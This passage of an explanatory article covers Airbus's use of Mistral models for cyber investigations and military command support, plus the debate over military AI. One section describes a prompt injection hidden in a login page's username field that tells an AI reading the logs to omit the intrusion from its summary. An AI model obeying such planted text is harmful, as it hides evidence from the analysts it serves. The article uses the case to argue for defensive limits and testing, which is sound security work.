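| Someone copies 4 GB of design files | 00:21 | UTC, 7 minutes fast | 00:14 |

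Sorting the events by their logged times puts the login last, nearly two hours after the copying. That would suggest an intruder who was already inside, perhaps an employee. Once the clocks are corrected, the login comes first and a stolen password looks more likely. Ordinary software should make these corrections, because they are simple arithmetic once someone knows how each clock is set.

The model can then propose a cause, which an analyst has to confirm. The analyst might phone the engineer, find out where the login came from and check whether the same address appears in other accounts' records. If the team wrongly blames a stolen password and changes it, an intruder who came in through a flaw in the remote-access system can return. To catch such errors, the assistant should link every claim to a log line and list evidence the analyst could look for that would contradict the proposed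 cause. Gaps in the logs also need checking, since intruders often delete logs.

Attackers can plant instructions to an AI in the evidence it analyses. For example, an attacker might use the username box of a login page to tell any AI reading the log to treat the login as an authorised exercise and leave it out of the summary. The log will record that text. A language model receives the analyst's request and the logs as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instruction. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because the investigators bring the instruction in with the evidence.

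Filters can remove many such instructions, but attackers can try as often as they like. If a filter stops 99% of them and an attacker plants 200 differently worded ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%, assuming the filter's failures are independent. It is safer to limit the damage. The assistant should work on read-only copies and be unable to delete evidence or close a case. If ordinary software also builds the timeline, the analyst can still see the login there when the summary omits it.

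The closest public parallel is a partnership that the French security company Orange Cyberdefense announced in October. The company gets early access to a variant of Large 4 for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), analysing traces and reconstructing attacks. Orange Cyberdefense says there will be access controls, traceability and security tests of the model, and that experts will remain responsible for all critical actions. These precautions are sensible, but the company has not published any results. Its models will run in European data centres, and feedback from its work there is meant to improve Mistral's model. Airbus would have to decide what feedback, if any, could leave an isolated network.

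Airbus could test an assistant on old investigations whose cause is known, after removing the final reports and planting some hostile instructions. It could then measure how often the assistant names the wrong cause and how much time it saves the analysts.

### The November extension and Stormshield

The scope of the cybersecurity extension that La Lettre reported on 17 November is still unclear, and neither Airbus nor Mistral appears to have announced it. La Lettre tagged the article "Stormshield". Stormshield is a subsidiary in Airbus's cyber business, which is part of Airbus Defence and Space, according to Airbus's *European End-to-End Integrator*. The tag makes it likely that the story involves Stormshield, but doesn't establish that the subsidiary will use or sell Mistral's models.

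Airbus's own security teams could be using Mistral's models to protect the group, which would be close to the cyber investigation work announced in May. Alternatively, the cyber business could be building them into products for its customers, a bigger step that would require the right to pass the models on. The timing fits the second possibility slightly better. In May, Mensch said Mistral would have a cybersecurity product for companies "this year", according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). By late October, Mistral had the variant for Orange Cyberdefense and had released Large 4 for download, which Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026) presented as giving companies more control over their cybersecurity.

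### Airbus's agents for commanders

Airbus is also developing a framework in which AI agents help military commanders make decisions. It has not said that the framework uses Mistral's models. Jonathan Debure, who leads the technical work at Airbus Defence and Space, said the company had "defined" around 90 specialised agents, which doesn't necessarily mean it has built them all.

In Airbus's examples, a data selector finds relevant images, sensor data and text, and a tasking agent sends assets such as drones or satellites to gather more. A commander might ask which ships near a port have stopped reporting their positions. The framework would choose the agents for the job, and the answer would appear on a map with the supporting data. Airbus eventually wants connected agents at every level of the armed forces, from soldiers' handheld devices to regional headquarters.

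The framework is meant to prevent hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and to make results traceable. Traceability is easier to achieve, because software can record which agent used which image, but it helps only if someone has time to check the records. Airbus has published no error rates.

Choosing the agents in real time makes the system flexible but hard to test. With 90 agents, there are more than 61 million possible sequences of four different agents. Most would make no sense, but Airbus can't test all the sequences that do. The tasking agent deserves the strictest limits, because sending a drone to the wrong place can reveal what a commander is interested in, and correcting a report can't undo that.

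### Mistral's agreements with armed forces

Mistral had military customers before the Airbus contract. In March 2025 it signed a memorandum with AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency, to research subjects including robotics, automation and on-board models, and to develop some products for French defence, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025). A wider deal from January 2026 gives the armed forces, and research institutions and agencies under the ministry, access to Mistral's models, products and scientists, as *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) reports.

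*Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, Alain Droniou, lists military uses of AI, including drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic unit called Pendragon.

Mistral also has contracts with the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg, and defence brings in 10% to 15% of its revenue, AFP reported. If that share held for all of 2026 and Mistral met its €1 billion revenue target, defence would bring in €100 million to €150 million.

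In December 2025, more than five months before the Mistral announcement, France's defence procurement agency awarded Airbus a separate contract worth up to €50 million to add AI to military weapons, information, communication and cybersecurity systems. The first stage will improve Spationav, France's maritime surveillance system, by automatically combining its data with satellite data, according to Airbus (2025). Airbus is working on this with AMIAD, so an Airbus-built military system could use Mistral's models under either Airbus's licences or the ministry's agreement. Neither Airbus nor Mistral has said that the Spationav work uses Mistral's models.

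### The dispute over military use

Airbus's main argument for military AI is that satellites, radars, drones, smartphones and social networks now produce so much data that only AI can process it quickly enough. This is convincing for sea surveillance, where nobody could study every image in time.

Mensch argues for European AI as a way to avoid dependence. About two weeks before the Airbus announcement, he told the French National Assembly that "you can't have the French military's source code scanned by Mythos", according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Mensch has a product to sell, but the concern is reasonable, because whoever runs a model that searches code for weaknesses could learn what they are. Großwald's *Airbus Partners With Mistral AI for Sovereign Models* also treats American clouds as unacceptable for such work. However,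 a weaker model may miss flaws that a stronger one would find. Keeping the source code secret partly makes up for this, since an attacker with a better model usually has less to examine.

The objection about error is strongest for command support. A code reviewer can spend a day on a difficult change, but Airbus promotes its agents for situations where every second counts. An officer who receives 40 recommendations an hour has 90 seconds to check each one. If the agents double that number, the officer has 45 seconds, and human control gets weaker even though the rules stay the same. Valentin told JDN that human control at the right point in the chain gives far more certainty than people had thought possible with machine learning. Airbus could test this by planting wrong recommendations in a military exercise and counting how many the officers reject as the pace increases.

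Mensch says that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". He told AFP that the defence ministry has much more legitimacy to make those choices than a technology supplier, whose responsibility is to choose its customers. Anthropic took the opposite view when it tried to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a legal fight with the Pentagon. Staff at Google DeepMind have protested against sales to the American and Israeli militaries.

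Mensch is right that a ministry answers to a parliament and a start-up doesn't, so the ministry should decide. But it can't decide well unless Mistral tells it how often a model fails and under what conditions. Airbus is even less able to leave the matter to its customers, because it has a contract to put AI into the weapons systems themselves.

Mensch also promised customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". Sovereignty here means control by a state, which may still let a weapon act without a person approving each attack. AFP reported that Mistral's smaller models could go into drones, which can be more effective if they act autonomously. Asked about AI escaping control, Mensch said Mistral always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them". The customer can unplug a system at a headquarters, but Mistral can't unplug a copy on an isolated Airbus server, and neither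 company may be able to reach a drone if an enemy has jammed its radio link.
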